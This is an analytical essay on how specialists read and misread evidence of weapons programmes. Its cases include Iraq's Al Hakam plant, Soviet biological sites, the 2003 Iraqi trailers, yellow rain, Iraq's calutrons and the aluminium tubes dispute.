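Weapons plants and civilian plants both have fermenters, so finding one leaves the odds that a plant makes weapons almost unchanged. A feature that is twice as likely in a weapons plant doubles those odds, and four such features multiply them by 16 if they are independent. But they often aren't independent. For example, a poor country under sanctions might build a chicken-feed factory from scrap, which would explain both undersized vessels and badly fitting pipes.

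### Al Hakam

Iraq began building the Al Hakam plant in the desert southwest of Baghdad in 1988. After the 1991 Gulf War, the United Nations created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and its missiles. Iraqi officials told UNSCOM that Al Hakam made a bacterial pesticide and single-cell protein, a chicken feed additive made of microbes.

UNSCOM suspected for years that Al Hakam was a weapons factory, and some inspectors were certain of it, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *The inspections maze*. But repeated visits failed to settle the matter. Jonathan Tucker, who went there with a UN team in February 1995, recalled that some uncertainty remained at the time.

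The site looked wrong from the outside, even to a non-specialist. It was remote, with guard towers and a high barbed-wire fence, and its buildings were unusually far apart, as if to contain a leak. Inspectors saw only three chickens. The equipment inside seemed legitimate at first glance, although workers had taken the fermenters from different plants and welded them together with pipes of different sizes.

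Specialists found mismatches that a general observer would have missed. Richard Spertzel, who led UNSCOM's biological team, noticed that the fermenters at Al Hakam held only 2,000 or 5,000 litres. Most commercial producers of single-cell protein would consider anything under 100,000 litres too small, so these were 20 to 50 times too small. Spertzel needed to know how the feed industry works as well as how weapons are made to see this, since a laboratory microbiologist might well have thought a 5,000-litre vessel enormous.

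Another team examined the pesticide line. The bacteria lacked the toxin crystals that kill insects, and the particles were so light that they would drift far downwind instead of landing on the field, so the product made little sense for its declared use. Inspectors also learned that much of the equipment and the whole biotechnology team had come from Salman Pak, a known biological weapons site.

French and Russian inspectors nevertheless raised the serious objection that a biological weapons plant would need a sophisticated ventilation and containment system to protect its staff, and Al Hakam had none. American and British inspectors thought Iraq wanted them to reason this way. Tucker believed the government had deliberately left out the system, putting its workers at risk, to avoid an obvious sign of a weapons programme.

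The French and Russian argument soundly described how a careful state would build such a plant, but its weakness was assuming that Iraq would be careful. Moodie, in *Science and Politics, People and Process*, a review of Smithson's book on UNSCOM, describes this as a wider problem among the inspectors. They came from countries with different safety standards and tended to assume that others would build a weapons programme as they would themselves.

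The missing ventilation was compatible with either an honest factory or a disguised one, so examining it further could not have resolved the dispute. UNSCOM resolved it using trade records. Its chairman, Rolf Ekéus, asked UN member states for their records of dual-use exports to Iraq, which showed that Iraq had ordered a ventilator of exactly the type the French and Russians considered necessary. By interviewing Iraqis and tracing project code names, UNSCOM established that the ventilator was meant for Al Hakam but that nobody had installed it.

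The same records showed that Iraq had imported 42 tonnes of growth medium, the nutrient on which microbes feed. Inspectors could find only 22 tonnes. The calculation was simple:

amount used = amount imported − amount remaining = 42 − 22 = 20 tonnes

Iraqi officials said that hospitals had used the missing 20 tonnes of growth medium in diagnostic tests. The Trench's *Biological weapon monitoring in Iraq*, an introduction to a history by the former UNSCOM inspector Gabriele Kraatz-Wadsack, explains that inspectors rejected this because neither the types nor the quantities of medium suited diagnostic work in Iraqi hospitals. Both suggested production on an industrial scale.

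In July 1995 Iraq admitted producing anthrax and botulinum toxin but still denied filling any warheads, according to the Monitor. It admitted to an offensive weapons programme only after Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the head of Iraq's weapons programme, defected in August. The Trench gives a slightly different chronology, in which Iraq had already admitted in July that Al Hakam existed solely to produce and weaponise biological agents.

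The French and Russian experts misread the evidence, although politics may have contributed. Victor Mizin, a Russian UNSCOM inspector, recalled that his government had vigorously supported Iraq and told everyone that Iraq had no biological weapons. The other inspectors' long hesitation is better described as caution than as a misreading, because they suspected the plant early but needed evidence that would convince governments.

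### The visits of 1991 to 1994

Soviet and Western specialists also inspected each other's laboratories. In 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, who had directed an institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain and described a large Soviet weapons programme that violated the 1972 treaty. David Kelly, a British microbiologist and weapons inspector who took part in the visits that followed, gives a history of them in *The Trilateral Agreement* (2002). He writes that Britain and the United States had gathered an impressive body of intelligence by the mid-1980s, but that only Pasechnik's account was credible enough to get their leaders' attention.

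In January 1991 an American and British team visited four institutes run by Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation that concealed much of the Soviet programme. Long negotiations had given the hosts time to clean up and prepare cover stories. At Obolensk they refused access to plague laboratories and to chambers for testing airborne particles, on quarantine grounds that Kelly calls spurious. At Koltsovo, technical staff admitted working on smallpox, and senior officials then contradicted them. In Leningrad, officials said that specialised milling machines were for grinding salt.

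The visitors were right not to believe these explanations. In January 1992 the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted to "a lag in implementing" the treaty. But the visitors, unlike most inspectors, could compare what their hosts told them with a recent description from an insider. The visitors' governments had chosen the four sites because Pasechnik knew them well.

A Soviet team made a return visit to Dugway Proving Ground in Utah, Fort Detrick in Maryland, Pine Bluff in Arkansas and a vaccine contractor in Pennsylvania. Kelly dates the visit to December 1991, while *Biological Weapons Arms Control* (Leitenberg, 1996) puts Russian visits to two of the sites in mid-1992. The team saw what was left of the offensive programme that the United States had run until 1969: dilapidated storage bunkers and derelict weapons-filling lines at Pine Bluff, partly dismantled test chambers at Fort Detrick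 and working test grids at Dugway.

The Soviet side claimed that the United States was keeping a "mothballed" capability that it could bring back into use. Kelly considers this an obvious attempt to match Western concerns about the active Soviet programme. If he is right, the Soviet officials were bargaining and had not misread the ruins.

Kelly worked for one of the governments in the dispute, but a member of the Soviet team supports him on the main point. Ken Alibek was deputy director of Biopreparat before he emigrated to the United States in 1992. In his memoir *Biohazard* (1999), written with Stephen Handelman, he recalls that the visit persuaded him the Americans no longer had an offensive programme. Alibek was writing for an American audience after changing sides, which is a reason for some caution. If his memory is accurate, at least one well-qualified visitor judged the American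 sites correctly while his government claimed the opposite. This resembles overruled expertise, if the officials who made the claim believed it.

Smithson describes how Soviet weapons scientists gained access to the programme in stages. At one stage, their superiors told them that their research would serve only to defend against an aggressive American programme. A visiting Soviet scientist who had worked for years on that understanding could sincerely have mistaken an abandoned American filling line for one held in reserve. To tell a plant in storage from one in ruins, an inspector needs some knowledge of engineering and a willingness to find that the threat never existed.

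In November 1992, on Yeltsin's orders, a commission of senior Russian academics examined the institute where Pasechnik had worked. American and British observers were there to watch, but according to Kelly they asked the questions while the Russian commissioners looked on. The commission concluded that the institute was doing nothing improper. The observers were frustrated by the work still going on there and by how superficial the inquiry was. The academics' credentials therefore lend little weight to their conclusion.

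In October 1993 and January 1994, Western teams returned to Obolensk and visited three other Russian sites, Pokrov, Berdsk and Omutninsk. At those three, they found evidence of activity after 1975, when the treaty came into force. The evidence included large-scale production in hardened buildings, chambers for testing airborne particles, space for weapons-filling lines and stronger containment than the current work required. According to a press account that Leitenberg quotes, the American and British inspections found "substantial infrastructure with no commercial purpose". As at Al Hakam, it was useful to ask what an ordinary business would have paid for, although here the buildings had too much protection for their declared use.

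On further visits in 1994, the Russians saw a plant at Vigo, Indiana, which then belonged to the drug company Pfizer. The United States had equipped it during the Second World War to grow anthrax and fill weapons, and the remains clearly dated from the 1940s. The Russians also went to Evans Medical in Liverpool because they were concerned that it made anthrax, but it packaged anthrax vaccine that another agency had produced. If their concern was sincere, it was a false alarm. This mistake was easy to make from a distance because the records of a vaccine business and a weapons plant can both mention anthrax.

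David Franz, an American army scientist who joined the visits, later said the Western side should have brought more scientists and experts. In his interview with the Virtual Biosecurity Center, he said his side had tried to force the Russians to confess instead of working with them on a common problem. He recalled that diplomats negotiating in Moscow in October 1994 sent him and a Russian colonel to another room to settle a disputed passage because it was "only science", and that the two finished in about twenty minutes. Franz's account supports using scientists to build trust and agree on wording, but he doesn't report that any Western team misread a site because it had too few scientists.

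### The Iraqi trailers of 2003

In April and May 2003, shortly after the invasion of Iraq, coalition forces recovered two trailers fitted with steel vessels, compressors, gas cylinders and cooling units. American analysts thought the trailers matched the account of an Iraqi chemical engineer, code-named Curveball, who had told Western intelligence that he managed one of several mobile plants for making biological weapons. His account was the main basis for what Colin Powell, the US secretary of state, had told the United Nations about such plants in February 2003.

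On 28 May the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) and the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) published *Iraqi Mobile Biological Warfare Agent Production Plants* (2003), which called the trailers and a laboratory truck "the strongest evidence to date" that Iraq was hiding a biological weapons programme. The next day President George W. Bush declared, "We have found the weapons of mass destruction."

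Several groups had examined the trailers by then. The Iraq Survey Group, the American-led body that searched for Iraq's weapons after the invasion, gives the fullest account. Military experts did a preliminary field investigation soon after the first trailer was captured and judged that the trailer could support limited biological production. Staff at Al Kindi, a state engineering establishment in Mosul, then said that the trailers were for making hydrogen. Scientific experts re-examined the equipment and reported that it was "possibly compatible" with making biological agents, with chemical processes that might include hydrogen production, or with both.

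By 19 May intelligence analysts had already given the White House a six-page paper on the trailers, according to *U.S. Analysts Link Iraq Labs to Germ Arms* (Miller and Broad, 2003). The Southeast Missourian's *Iraqi trailers called top evidence of bioweapons program* reported that another team of international experts reached Iraq on 24 May and expected to need a few more days. On 27 May a Defense Intelligence Agency team, very probably the same one, faxed its preliminary findings to Washington. The Pentagon confirmed the fax three years later, according to *White House denies report on Iraq WMD* (Holland, 2006).

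Joby Warrick's *Lacking Biolabs, Trailers Carried the Case for War*, published in the Washington Post in April 2006, made this team's findings public. Warrick described nine American and British civilian scientists and engineers with long experience in the technical fields involved in making biological weapons. They had unanimously concluded that the trailers had nothing to do with such weapons. The CIA and DIA published the opposite conclusion the day after receiving the team's fax.

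The Iraq Survey Group later brought in specialists in fermentation technology and bio-manufacturing. They compared the first, more complete trailer with what each proposed use would require. The group concluded that Al Kindi had built both trailers to make hydrogen for weather balloons, which Republican Guard artillery units used.

| What examiners found | CIA and DIA, May 2003 | Iraq Survey Group |
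| --- | --- | --- |
| A system that collects and compresses gas | Hides the exhaust from weapons production | Stores the hydrogen, and is far too small for the exhaust from fermentation |
| A large cooling unit | Corrects overheating in an older design | Suits a reaction that gives off a lot of heat, and exceeds what fermentation needs |
| Caustic residue in the vessel | Possible sign of decontamination | Fits the chemical process for making hydrogen |
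| No biological agent in the samples | Expected, because Iraq had probably cleaned the trailer | No protein, and too little phosphorus and sulphur for normal biological production |
| No means of sterilising the system | Other trailers, not yet found, would prepare sterile nutrients | Makes the vessel impractical as a fermenter |

Unwanted microbes can ruin a batch in a fermenter by outgrowing the intended microbe. The trailer had no way to sterilise its vessel, and its simple filters couldn't supply sterile air or water. It also lacked basic instruments to monitor what happened inside. The placement of the pipes made it impossible to fill or empty the vessel completely. Operators could have used only 633 litres of its nominal capacity of about 865, or 73 percent. The specialists admitted that the cooling unit was weaker evidence, since operators could turn it down and the builders may have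 used whatever they had.

The CIA and DIA analysts considered hydrogen production but called it a plausible cover story. They objected that the trailer would be an inefficient generator, larger than the units armies normally use for weather balloons. That criticism of the engineering was fair, and comments from the Republican Guard artillery, preserved in Al Kindi's papers, also describe the unit as too bulky and not rugged enough. But the trailer's flaws as a hydrogen generator were not evidence that it was a weapons plant.

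The analysts' treatment of the gas system was less defensible. They wrote that it "strongly indicates" an attempt to conceal production, but then acknowledged, when discussing hydrogen, that both the gas system and the caustic were consistent with either use. A feature that both explanations predict equally well has a ratio of 1 in the odds formula, so the gas system should not have changed their opinion.

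The analysts similarly explained away contrary evidence. The trailers lacked the reinforced floors and hydraulic legs that the engineer had described, and they had a cooling unit that was not in the description. The analysts took these differences for design improvements. They also said that they did not expect the samples to contain a biological agent, because they suspected that the Iraqis had decontaminated the vehicle. Each explanation was possible, but together they meant that hardly anything on the trailer could have counted against the theory.

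American and British inspectors had reasoned similarly at Al Hakam, where they correctly took the missing ventilation for a disguise. But UNSCOM later found separate evidence there in the ventilator order and the missing growth medium. In 2003, most of the confidence came from the engineer's testimony. Broad (2003) reported an official as saying that it came mainly from the similarity between Iraqi sources' testimony and the trailers. A senior CIA analyst quoted by SpaceWar conceded that analysts had no "physical, concrete evidence", such as a bucket of botulinum. The Iraq Survey Group (2004) later judged the engineer's reliability "highly questionable".

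Officials had shown the engineer a picture of the trailer among photographs of unrelated equipment, and he picked it out as a weapons plant. This was a weak test because someone who had only heard that the plants were trailers with tanks on them could have passed it. A stronger test would have included pictures of other trailer-mounted chemical plants, such as hydrogen generators.

Some of the other support came from the CIA's own work. In December 2002, a senior official's assistant wrote that American contractors had confirmed the design and that "it works". The contractor had apparently only produced drawings, based on what CIA staff thought such a plant would require, according to *Further Information Regarding US Government Attribution of a Mobile Biological Production Capacity* (Leitenberg, 2006). Nobody seems to have built a model or grown anything in one.

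ISIS (2003), a research institute that follows weapons programmes, criticised the analysts for reaching their conclusion by eliminating alternatives. That method works only if the list of alternatives is complete and each rejection is well founded. The analysts had the correct answer on their list but rejected it. They had also treated the lack of a declaration of the system to the United Nations as evidence against Iraq, but the Iraq Survey Group found that Al Kindi's submission for the December 2002 declaration mentioned a production station for hydrogen gas.

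Experts were partly responsible for the misreading of the trailers. The CIA and DIA wrote that coalition experts in fermentation and systems engineering could not identify any legitimate industrial use for them. William Patrick, a former senior official in the American biological weapons programme, told the New York Times that there was "no doubt in my mind" and called the trailer a simple production facility for an organism like anthrax. Few people alive knew as much about the hazard as Patrick did, but that knowledge may not have helped him recognise a hydrogen generator. No document establishes that this was why he went wrong.

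The DIA team's experts seem to have been overruled, because officials published the opposite of their finding within a day, but the evidence is not quite conclusive. The Iraq Survey Group describes only two examinations before its own, and the report of the second is much more hedged than the unanimous finding that Warrick described. If both accounts describe the same team, its written findings may have given Washington less reason to stop than its members later remembered. If they describe different teams, the Iraq Survey Group left out the clearest dissent. The newspaper report that another team arrived on 24 May, after two groups had already seen the trailers, suggests that they were different teams.

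An intelligence official told Warrick that a preliminary field report was no reason to change an assessment the agencies had already agreed on. That rule is reasonable for routine reports, but here it gave the least weight to the people who had most recently examined the object. The White House called the Post's story reckless and denied that Bush had known the claim was untrue. The fax and its date don't show what the president had been told. According to Leitenberg, CIA director George Tenet still presented the question as open in February 2004.

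### Yellow rain

The yellow rain dispute comes closest to a case where expertise was missing, although scholars still disagree about whether the original interpretation of the evidence was wrong. In September 1981 the US secretary of state, Alexander Haig, announced that the United States had physical evidence of toxin weapons in Southeast Asia. Hmong refugees from Laos had described aircraft releasing a yellow substance, after which people fell sick and died. An American laboratory found trichothecenes, poisons that certain moulds produce, on a leaf and stem from Cambodia. The US government accused the Soviet Union of supplying the weapons to its allies.

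Scientists who examined yellow spots from the alleged attacks then found that they consisted largely of pollen. American officials suggested that the weapon's makers had added it deliberately. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, thought there was a simpler explanation and sought out people who knew about pollen and bees. Meselson and colleagues, including the honeybee researcher Thomas Seeley and the Smithsonian pollen specialist Joan Nowicke, set out their case in *Yellow Rain* (1985), an article in Scientific American.

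The researchers argued that the spots were bee droppings. The pollen in them came from local plants that bees visit, and the grains had lost their protein, as they do when a bee digests them. Pollen collected for use in a weapon would normally still contain its protein. Wild Asian honeybees also leave their nests in large numbers to defecate, and their droppings can fall as a yellow shower over a wide area while the bees fly too high for people below to notice. The researchers experienced such a shower in Thailand. In the 1970s, Chinese scientists had already traced a similar yellow shower in China to bees.

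A chemist or toxicologist could hardly have recognised this, because it took expertise in insects and pollen. But the lack of a bee specialist can't explain the whole episode, because pollen doesn't account for the toxins. That part of the case depended on chemistry, and it weakened when American army chemists and British government scientists tested many more samples without confirming the poisons. In *Yellow Rain: The Story Collapses* (1987), Julian Robinson, Jeanne Guillemin and Meselson also cited government records showing that American investigators had struggled to corroborate the refugees' accounts in repeat interviews.

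People who reject the natural explanation argue that bee droppings could explain the yellow spots, but not the illnesses and deaths that refugees reported, nor their descriptions of aircraft and of smoke in other colours. Negative tests may also mean little if the toxins had broken down before the samples reached a laboratory. Rebecca Katz and Burton Singer (2007), in *Can an attribution assessment be made for Yellow Rain?*, reviewed medical records, interviews and declassified documents and concluded that the evidence as a whole supported the allegation of attacks.

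The two positions are partly compatible, because somebody could have attacked the Hmong with a chemical while bees produced the spots that people collected afterwards. The pollen evidence is strong enough that the spots no longer support the case for a toxin weapon. The remaining evidence is testimony about real suffering and a few positive chemical results that later laboratories could not repeat. The US government has never withdrawn the accusation.

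## How were nuclear clues misread, and who read them correctly?

Experts underestimated Iraq's nuclear programme and then, within twelve years, overestimated it. Before the 1991 Gulf War they missed a large effort to make bomb material, some of it on a site that inspectors visited. In October 2002 most American intelligence agencies wrongly concluded that Iraq was rebuilding its programme, which had ended in 1991. The first error contributed to the second, because analysts remembered being surprised and feared it would happen again.

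Both disputes were about enrichment, which raises the share of uranium-235, the lighter form of uranium that bomb makers need. Natural uranium contains less than 1 percent uranium-235, and nearly all the rest is uranium-238. The two forms behave almost identically in chemical reactions, so most enrichment methods use the small difference in their mass. A calutron bends a beam of charged uranium atoms with a strong magnet, and the lighter atoms follow a tighter curve. A gas centrifuge spins uranium gas so fast that the heavier atoms collect near the wall.

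### Why inspectors missed the calutrons

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries without nuclear weapons keep their promise under the Non-Proliferation Treaty not to divert nuclear material to bombs. Iraq had joined the treaty. Davis and Kay, in *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program* (1992), explain that these checks covered only material a state had declared, not whole sites. Jay Davis, an accelerator specialist from the Lawrence Livermore laboratory, served on two of the 1991 inspection teams in Iraq, and David Kay led three.

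IAEA inspectors visited two working reactors at Tuwaitha, a research centre near Baghdad, while Iraqi scientists on the same site built several generations of calutrons. The agency could have called for a special inspection of undeclared activity, but it had never done so anywhere, and no treaty member had asked for one in Iraq or offered evidence to justify it. The IAEA's directors also had a policy of not working with intelligence agencies. So even a calutron expert on the inspection team would have seen only the reactors and their fuel.

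Intelligence agencies had no such restriction, and they missed the calutrons too. The United States had used calutrons during the Second World War to enrich uranium for the Hiroshima bomb, but by the 1980s specialists considered them obsolete. The Los Angeles Times (1991) reported that the method was so costly, old and inefficient that proliferation experts had virtually overlooked it. The US government had declassified most of the information about it after the war because officials no longer thought it critical.

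The experts were right that calutrons were inefficient, but Iraq had reasons to accept that. It had plenty of cheap hydroelectric power, much of it unused. No export controls applied to the parts, and Iraqi engineers could start from published American data. They had considered another method, gaseous diffusion, but dropped it partly because they expected buying the supplies to attract attention. They also used modern electronics to improve on the wartime machines, aiming to keep each one running more than half the time. Davis and Kay think the failure to allow for such improvements was an important part of the misjudgement.

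Iraqi officials also disguised what they bought. The state electricity company ordered the magnets' huge iron cores from Europe unfinished, with specifications chosen to look harmless, and Iraqi factories did the final machining. Davis and Kay leave open whether the quantity of ordinary equipment Iraq was buying should have raised suspicion anyway. They suggest that policy may also have played a part, since the United States leaned towards Iraq during its war with Iran in the 1980s.

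Davis and Kay call the failure to detect Iraq's calutron program a major error by intelligence agencies, the IAEA and independent experts. Some specialists still found the program hard to believe after inspectors had begun to uncover the evidence. In the terms used for the biological cases, this was mistaken expertise. Many people knew how a calutron worked, but they judged whether Iraq would use one by what an advanced country would choose, much as the French and Russian inspectors judged Al Hakam by how a careful state would build it.

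The physicist Gsponer claims in *Iraq's calutrons* (2001) that he worked out in 1979 that Iraq intended to use calutrons. He wrote his report on this only in 1995, four years after they were discovered. Iraqi scientists gave inspectors a later date, saying that Iraq turned to enrichment after Israel bombed its Osirak reactor in 1981. The scientists had an interest in blaming Israel, so their account doesn't refute Gsponer's, but no independent evidence confirms his.

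### How the calutrons came to light

American forces bombed Tarmiya, Iraq's main calutron plant, before they knew what it was. During the war they identified the large complex north of Baghdad as a possible centrifuge or missile factory. An aircraft diverted from another mission hit its biggest building with a few rockets, and reconnaissance then showed hundreds of people carrying equipment out. This convinced the Americans that the site mattered, and large air raids destroyed both Tarmiya and an identical complex at Ash Sharqat.

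After the ceasefire, the UN Security Council assigned the IAEA to inspect Iraq's nuclear programme. According to the IAEA, the first team left Vienna on 14 May 1991, led by Demetrius Perricos of its safeguards department. The new teams added weapons designers and enrichment specialists to the agency's own staff, who mainly knew the civilian fuel cycle. They could also use intelligence from member states, which the IAEA would probably have refused before the war.

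The first team ruled out Tarmiya as a centrifuge plant or a missile factory. Its main building measured about 80 by 120 metres, and buildings on either side held more than a hundred one-megawatt transformers. Davis and Kay write that the power supply and the layout pointed to electromagnetic separation. Inspectors would have found no military defences at the site, and the teams learned only later that the whole surrounding area was closed to civilians.

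While the team was still in Iraq, a defector fled the country and said he had worked as an electrical engineer on a huge calutron project. His testimony made the other evidence much easier to interpret. Observers had meanwhile seen Iraqis repeatedly burying, uncovering and moving large circular objects near Tuwaitha and Tarmiya. At the end of June, American officials told the Los Angeles Times (1991) that they had learned that month of a calutron system the bombing had missed.

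On 23 June Iraqi officials refused to let inspectors into a military base where some of this equipment stood in boxes. When they opened the gates three days later, the base was empty. On 28 June Kay's team arrived without notice at a second base, near Fallujah. Officials again refused entry but let some inspectors climb a water tower, where they saw about 100 trucks leaving through the desert behind the base. Other inspectors drove around the base and photographed the convoy while Iraqi security men fired at them. The Los Angeles Times (1992) reported that analysts in Washington had tracked the discs to this base by satellite and alerted Kay.

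Under pressure from the UN, Iraq then declared its enrichment programmes. Eight separators had been running at Tarmiya when the war began, in a hall designed for 70. At full design output, the plant could have produced enough material for one or two bombs a year. Iraq declared a total output of about 600 grams of uranium, enriched on average to only 4 percent, but the planned type of bomb needed more than 90 percent.

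### The wartime veterans

Y-12, the plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, that ran the wartime calutrons, says one of its own veterans identified the Iraqi sites. By its account, the chemist John Googin joined the staff in May 1944 and worked there for almost fifty years. In 1991 he helped review photographs and other data from the inspections and quickly identified the places where Iraq was trying to build separation plants. Y-12 says missiles later destroyed all of them.

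That sequence can't be right for the two main plants. Aircraft had destroyed Tarmiya and Ash Sharqat during the war, months before inspectors photographed anything. Davis and Kay mention no wartime veteran and credit the defector, the overhead pictures and the inspectors on the ground. Googin may well have recognised the equipment, and his confirmation would have been valuable while other experts still had doubts. But the published record doesn't show that he or any other veteran made the discovery.

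It also doesn't show that wartime experience was necessary. Calutrons and particle accelerators both use strong magnets to steer charged particles, so Davis's field had probably prepared him to interpret a hall full of magnets. Kay wasn't a physicist by training. In an oral history for the United Nations, he recalled sitting in on physics seminars, though not at the level of people who could do the work. He contributed by getting specialists to the evidence before Iraqi officials could move it.

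Kay's success didn't make him reliable on the later question of whether Iraq had new weapons programmes. *Twenty years ago in Iraq, ignoring the expert weapons inspectors*, published by the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, recounts that he became a popular television commentator and promoted dubious claims about such programmes. He then headed the Iraq Survey Group, and in January 2004 he told Congress that "we were almost all wrong".

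### The aluminium tubes

American agencies had judged in November 1990 that Iraq was unlikely to have a nuclear weapon until the late 1990s. Davis and Kay's article estimated that Iraq had been only 18 to 30 months from having enough material for one. The *Case Study* (2005) by the WMD Commission, a presidential commission led by Charles Robb and Laurence Silberman, describes how much the discovery that Iraq had been this close influenced analysts for the next decade. They expected Iraq to try again and to hide it well, but by the end of 2000 they had seen no firm evidence that it had restarted its nuclear program.

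*Alluminium tubes*, a copy of a New York Times investigation, reports that the agencies learned early in 2001 of Iraq's plan to buy 60,000 high-strength aluminium tubes from Hong Kong. Authorities seized a shipment that June, which gave American analysts samples to examine. The tubes were made of 7075-T6 alloy and measured 81 millimetres across and about 900 millimetres long. Export controls covered such tubes because they could serve as rotors, the spinning part of a centrifuge.

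The CIA concluded that Iraq wanted the tubes for centrifuges. Its analysts argued that the alloy, dimensions, price and precision all far exceeded what a rocket needed. Centrifuge specialists at the Department of Energy, which runs the American nuclear laboratories, thought Iraq more likely wanted the tubes for the Nasser 81, a short-range artillery rocket. They agreed with the CIA that someone could make a centrifuge from the tubes. The CIA told policymakers about this agreement, and many analysts treated it as support for the nuclear explanation, although it didn't show why Iraq wanted the tubes.

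### Would the tubes have made good centrifuges?

A rotor needs enough room inside for the gas and walls that are light but strong enough to withstand the spinning. The Department of Energy thought these tubes were too narrow and their walls too thick.

The CIA asked Oak Ridge National Laboratory, a Department of Energy laboratory, to examine how well a centrifuge made with the aluminium tubes would work. The laboratory found that it could enrich uranium, but inefficiently. A prototype with carbon-fibre rotors, which Iraq had built with German help before 1991, had four to five times the capacity. With the aluminium tubes, Iraq would have needed 10,000 to 14,000 centrifuges to enrich enough uranium for one bomb a year. It was seeking enough tubes for 100,000 or more, and the Department of Energy pointed out that no country secretly pursuing a bomb had ever run centrifuges on that scale.

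CIA analysts replied that Iraq would build whatever centrifuge it could, even if better designs existed. The only centrifuges it had built without much foreign help were old designs with aluminium rotors. The analysts' argument was a reasonable lesson from the calutrons, where experts had gone wrong by assuming that Iraq would reject an inefficient method. But the two old designs they compared with the tubes gave their argument little support. One, by the American physicist Jesse Beams, had never worked beyond a pilot plant. The other, by Gernot Zippe, had thinner walls than the tubes, even on the CIA's generous reading of the published description.

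The CIA also hired a contractor to spin a tube to see whether it broke. In the first test, the tube reached 60,000 revolutions per minute. Further tests in January 2003 at first suggested that the tubes were too weak. The CIA objected that the contractors hadn't distinguished tube failures from test equipment failures. The contractors then supplied a correction. The CIA took it as proof that the tubes were strong enough, but the Department of Energy didn't accept it. Even a clear success would have revealed little about what the tubes were for, because rockets also need strong tubes.

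### Did they fit a rocket?

The tubes had exactly the same dimensions, including wall thickness, as those Iraq had used in its Nasser 81 rocket in 1996. Iraq had also declared to the IAEA that year that it made the rocket from the same alloy. A centrifuge designer would have had little reason to choose both the diameter and the wall thickness of an existing rocket, so the match was strong evidence that the tubes were for rockets.

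CIA analysts called the rocket a cover story. Iraq could have copied the rocket's dimensions to hide a centrifuge programme, but only by accepting a much worse centrifuge. Jaffar Dhia Jaffar, who had run Iraq's enrichment programme before 1991, later said the disguise would hardly have helped, because sanctions made it difficult for Iraq to import anything, even for rockets.

The precision was harder to explain. Iraq demanded tight tolerances, meaning that a part's size could differ only slightly from its specification, and this seemed unnecessary for a cheap rocket that armies fire in large numbers. The Iraq Survey Group's *Nuclear*, a volume of its 2004 report, traces the tolerances to a committee that Iraq set up in 2000 because the rockets scattered too widely. Committee members thought the scatter was partly due to differences in mass between rockets.

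| Finished rocket tube | Drawing of 1997 | After the 2000 committee |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Outer diameter | 81.0 mm, ±0.2 | 81.0 mm, +0 / −0.1 |
| Inner diameter | 74.4 mm, +0.1 / −0.3 | 74.4 mm, +0.1 / −0 |
| Mass | 1,820 g, ±150 | 1,828 g, ±30 |

The chief designer said that the limit of 30 grams on the mass led to the limits on the diameters, and the numbers support him. The heaviest permitted tube is 81.0 millimetres across on the outside and 74.4 on the inside. The lightest is 80.9 and 74.5. For a tube 868 millimetres long, in an alloy that weighs about 2.8 grams per cubic centimetre, the difference in mass is

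2.8 × 86.8 × (π/4) × [(8.10² − 8.09²) + (7.45² − 7.44²)] ≈ 59 grams

with the diameters in centimetres. A limit of 30 grams either way allows a difference of 60. The specifications that worried the CIA were therefore almost exactly what an engineer would get by starting from the committee's limit on mass.

Early in 2002, Iraq tightened another tolerance, on how much the wall's thickness could vary. Factory officials had set the limit at half of what they reportedly needed, to make sure the finished parts would pass military inspection. The analysts had no access to the factory and couldn't have known this, but the Department of Energy had suggested a similar explanation before the war. It argued that inexperienced engineers often demand too much precision when they copy foreign equipment, and Iraq had copied the Nasser 81 from an Italian rocket, the Medusa. Brookings' *Technical Difficulties*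 explains that engineers who lack confidence in their own skill will imitate the original as closely as they can.

The tolerances weren't a good match for centrifuges either, because they were looser than those Iraq had used in its centrifuges before 1991. Iraq would also have had to machine the tubes extensively to turn them into rotors, which would have made the precision of the original surface pointless.

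The coating also had an ordinary explanation. Iraq wanted the tubes anodised, or coated with a protective layer of oxide, and shipped with care. In the 1980s it had bought uncoated German tubes for the same rocket and stacked them outdoors, where they corroded. Rocket engineers blamed some misfires on the resulting pits. The agencies described the price of up to $17.50 a tube as high, but an American manufacturer quoted the Department of Energy $19.27 for a tube without the tight tolerances.

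### The Army's rocket specialists

The National Ground Intelligence Center (NGIC), part of the US Army, was the government's recognised authority on conventional weapons, so it should have been best placed to say whether the tubes suited a rocket. In September 2002, NGIC judged it "highly unlikely" that they did.

NGIC was wrong about the alloy. Manufacturers in Russia, Switzerland and twelve other countries had used it in rockets, and NGIC later conceded to the Senate that lightweight rockets of this type typically use it. NGIC called the tolerances excessive without knowing the tolerances of the Nasser 81, the Medusa or comparable American rockets. It also thought the walls were too thick for a rocket, although they were the same thickness as those of the rocket Iraq already had.

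NGIC's two main rocket analysts said they hadn't known the Nasser 81's dimensions. The Department of Energy had published them in a report within the government in August 2001, but the analysts said they never received it and had no access to the IAEA's information. If so, poor circulation of documents explains part of the error. The WMD Commission still held that the analysts could and should have looked harder, and it agreed with the Senate Intelligence Committee that NGIC's work was a "serious lapse".

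NGIC's reputation made the mistake worse. CIA analysts became more confident that the tubes were for centrifuges because the national experts on rockets had ruled out rockets, and the CIA cited NGIC's status when it reported the disagreement. In early September 2002 a CIA officer proposed tracking down the Medusa's specifications. The agency refused, saying it had already judged the tubes to be for centrifuges.

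NGIC's specialists belonged to the right field but didn't know the particular rocket. Anyone choosing a reviewer for evidence about AI and biology would similarly have to ask whether the reviewer has used the specific technique in the test. A virologist who has never used it may know little more about it than NGIC did about the Nasser 81.

### The estimate and its dissenters

In October 2002 the American intelligence agencies set out their joint view in a National Intelligence Estimate. Most of them judged, with moderate confidence, that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme, and called the tubes "compelling evidence". The agencies responsible for intercepted communications and satellite imagery sided with the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency, but they had no special expertise in rotors or rockets, so their support added little to the technical case.

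The Department of Energy and the State Department's Bureau of Intelligence and Research dissented on the tubes. The most relevant specialists were overruled, although the estimate recorded their objection. The Department of Energy still agreed that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme, based on attempts to buy magnets and balancing machines, the reassembly of former nuclear staff and reports that Iraq had sought uranium from Niger. The WMD Commission called this position flawed because the other evidence was so thin. The department's experts had been right about the tubes, but their technical expertise gave the department no comparable advantage in judging reports from Africa.

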